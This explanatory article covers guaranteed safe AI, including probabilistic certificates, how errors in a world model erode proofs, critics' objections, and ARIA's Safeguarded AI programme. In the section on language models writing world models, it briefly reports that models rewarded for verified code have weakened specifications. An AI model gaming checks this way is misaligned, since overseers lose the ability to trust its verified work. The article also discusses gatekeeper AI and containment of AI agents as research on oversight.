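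When outcomes depend partly on chance, a certificate can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of failure. A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If it is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in a thousand. In the same way, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever holding £1,000.

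In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond*, Delgrange (2026) points out that current methods of this kind make strong assumptions or don't work for large problems. Some need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and others need an exact description of how the system moves.

### What a slightly wrong world model does to a guarantee

A proof can still be worth something when the world model is imperfect. Suppose someone has proved that a system obeys its specification for n steps in the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the system will obey the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

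(1 − ε)ⁿ

For instance, let ε be 0.0001, so that the model is right 99.99% of the time.

| Steps | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

A machine that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. A 99% guarantee over that period would require an ε of about one in a million.

The true probability may be much higher, because many errors in a model do no harm. But the formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε, which is zero after 10,000 steps.

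Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system run only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This helps if engineers use each break to compare the model with new observations and correct it. If they restart the system with the same model, 100 runs of 100 steps are no safer than one run of 10,000 steps.

The right value for ε is also hard to find because it depends on the system's own choices. Suppose a model is right about 99 of a warehouse's 100 routes but wrongly predicts that the last one, a shortcut, is fast and free of forklifts. On randomly chosen routes, the model is right 99% of the time. But a planner looking for the fastest safe route picks the shortcut every time, so the model is always wrong about the routes the robot actually takes. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that planners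 tend to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system is safe.

Delgrange discusses a similar shortcut and proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data about it. The robot would keep learning its world model, and the verifier would track where that model is reliable. One existing technique maintains a set of all the models that fit the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. So far this technique works mainly for small problems and with data collected in advance.

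Delgrange also proposes having a language model write new world models as short programs. If a corridor is blocked, for example, the language model revises the program and the specification, a model checker looks for counterexamples, and these steps repeat until the check succeeds. A language model that can change the specification might weaken it, as models rewarded for verified code have done. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own.

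### The case against guarantees, and the replies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that it can protect people from the dangers they worry about most. Their argument has five premises:

1. Proofs are about symbols, not about physical things.
2. The most serious threats from AI involve bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model.
3. Even with a good model, nobody could collect the data about the present state of the world that it would need.
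4. AI will not solve these problems until it is already dangerous.
5. People can't easily check that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

They conclude that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against these threats in the near future.

Proofs about software don't cover the physical system it controls, as the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars illustrates. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to rule out failures caused by bugs in the lander's software. They proved nothing about the descent through the atmosphere or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

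Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't make the beliefs true. The two sides use "guarantee" differently. The critics mean a proof that the machine will behave well in reality, which Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 argument already rules out. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an upper limit on the probability of failure that holds if the world model is right.

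The critics' main example of complexity is a DNA synthesizer. They argue that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

A narrower specification avoids the simulation. A synthesizer that must refuse certain known pathogens has to compare each order with a list, and a rule for this might be

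for every order s and every listed pathogen p: s and p have no stretch of 50 letters in common

Proving that the software obeys this rule is realistic today. But the rule doesn't cover a virus that nobody has listed, or a customer who orders shorter pieces and joins them. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a "bioengineering agent" that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. That would require a world model that relates molecules to disease, so the critics' objection applies in full.

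People are another source of complexity. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest *nondeterministic* models, which allow for everything a person might do without predicting what they will do. For example, a model of a pedestrian could allow any movement at up to 3 metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe however the pedestrian moves within that limit. RSS treats the car in front in much the same way.

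This works when a short list of physical limits covers what people can do, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot that mustn't spread misinformation. Readers might post an answer online, put it in a speech or quote half of it, and even a true statement can mislead people out of context. If the model of people's behavior allows all of this, a chatbot can be proven never to misinform anyone only if it never answers.

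Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, it must be possible to model the world accurately. But a verifier may need a much better model than an attacker does, because it has to rule out every plan that would work, while the attacker needs to understand only one.

Some of the data these guarantees would need is missing. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map filled 1.4 petabytes, so at that rate a complete brain would need more than a million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics couldn't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because this also depends on the state of the cells it meets.

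They propose estimating the missing facts from data and carrying the uncertainty through the proof. This can work for the battery, whose certificate holds for any starting temperature from 20 to 50 degrees, so nobody has to measure the exact one. For a human body, the range of possible states is so wide that a verifier might conclude only that the risk is between 0 and 1, which is true but useless as a guarantee.

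**Help from AI.** The critics accepted that AI would probably help with proofs, but they doubted that it would help with models and specifications, on which experts had already spent millions of hours. They argued that an AI system as good as a human expert would just add more hours of the same work. They thought only a superintelligent system would make a decisive difference, and by the time one existed it would be too late.

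Progress in 2026 has weakened this premise more than any other. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that large numbers of AI agents can contribute much more to a project than a few extra experts could, and AI has also become good at writing specifications for short functions. Dalrymple and colleagues had expected better AI to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two versions differ. Some tools now do this.

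None of these results involved a model of a body or a society, so the premise about complexity mostly still holds. The premise about missing data is no weaker, because somebody still has to measure cells and brains. The premise about symbols and the things they stand for concerns what proofs are, so no progress in AI could refute it.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that countries or companies that distrust each other could check the same certificate, much as inspections made nuclear treaties possible. The critics object that a buyer can't tell whether a DNA synthesizer has the circuits described in its proof, or whether it has a hidden way to bypass them. Users of an online chatbot don't have the machine to inspect.

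For software, part of this problem has a solution. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), Google DeepMind published the files behind its proofs about Signal's encryption code, so other people can run the checker themselves. They still have to find out whether their own phones run that code. Ammann lists the problem among those her programme has yet to solve and mentions techniques that might help, such as *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it.

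The critics are right about broad guarantees, such as a proof that a chatbot never misinforms or that a DNA sequence is harmless. Their argument is much weaker against narrow guarantees, such as the rule about listed pathogens or the limit on the battery's temperature, because these need only a small world model that engineers can test.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that ARIA started in 2024 with David Dalrymple as its director. It originally aimed to develop what ARIA (2025) calls "gatekeeper" AI, which would use world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents. The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. In April 2025 the University of Oxford announced that nine British teams would work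 on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). For machine learning, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organization and invited applications until 1 October.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, which made a team dedicated to developing them much less valuable. He had already thought that probably none of the applicants would be selected.

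ARIA later also cancelled its second call for applications in the physical world, though the existing projects could finish. ARIA explains on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the projects were supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone as a general chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous systems openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. Its decision was based on how companies release AI, so it doesn't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible.

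Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Her new plan, from May 2026, moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools and gives up on early international agreement about gatekeepers. It distinguishes two directions of progress:

- **Scope** is the kinds of system that people can model and verify. It grows when they move from software to systems with continuous motion, chance, people or learned components.
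- **Scale** is how close verified work gets to real use. It grows when they move from toy examples to whole systems that people maintain, change and attack.

On this distinction, most of the results of 2026 are about scale. Claude's proofs for open-source libraries cover far more code than earlier projects did, but they still concern software and use a familiar kind of specification. A proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable through a storm would extend the scope. The programme still funds research on this. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a list of its theory projects, marks 15 of 22 as active. These include one on supermartingales, one led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, and separate projects by Capucci and Myers, who worked out the rule for combining Lyapunov functions.

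The applications now start with cybersecurity, partly because an earlier programme succeeded there. DARPA's HACMS put verified software into real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew, and hired experts to attack it. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks. In *The HACMS program* (2017), Fisher, Launchbury and Richards say such work became possible because of faster processors, better automation, and the decision to write code and proofs together instead of verifying old code. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

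The helicopter is good evidence that proofs can protect software inside a physical machine from hackers. But like the Mars lander's proof, it provides little evidence about physical behavior, such as whether the aircraft can fly safely in a storm.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that defenders can eventually gain the advantage over attackers who work purely by sending data to a computer. If software is proven to behave only as its designers intended, these attackers have no flaws left to exploit. The argument does not cover attacks that rely on tricking employees, badly configured systems, tampered supplies or physical side channels. By the estimate ARIA uses, purely digital attacks cause 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

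ARIA acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may fail in use, so it planned to test the proofs in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, independent attackers try to break it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attacks are a form of validation, like the hacks that programmers submit on Codeforces.

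ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Under the call's schedule, the first projects start in September 2026 and all end by late November 2027. ARIA's page describes their aims but doesn't yet report any attacks or finished proofs.

One of the earlier projects on physical applications, led by the start-up HASH, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Such interviews are a sensible way to find out what a specification should contain, but ARIA doesn't report a proof about a working supply chain.
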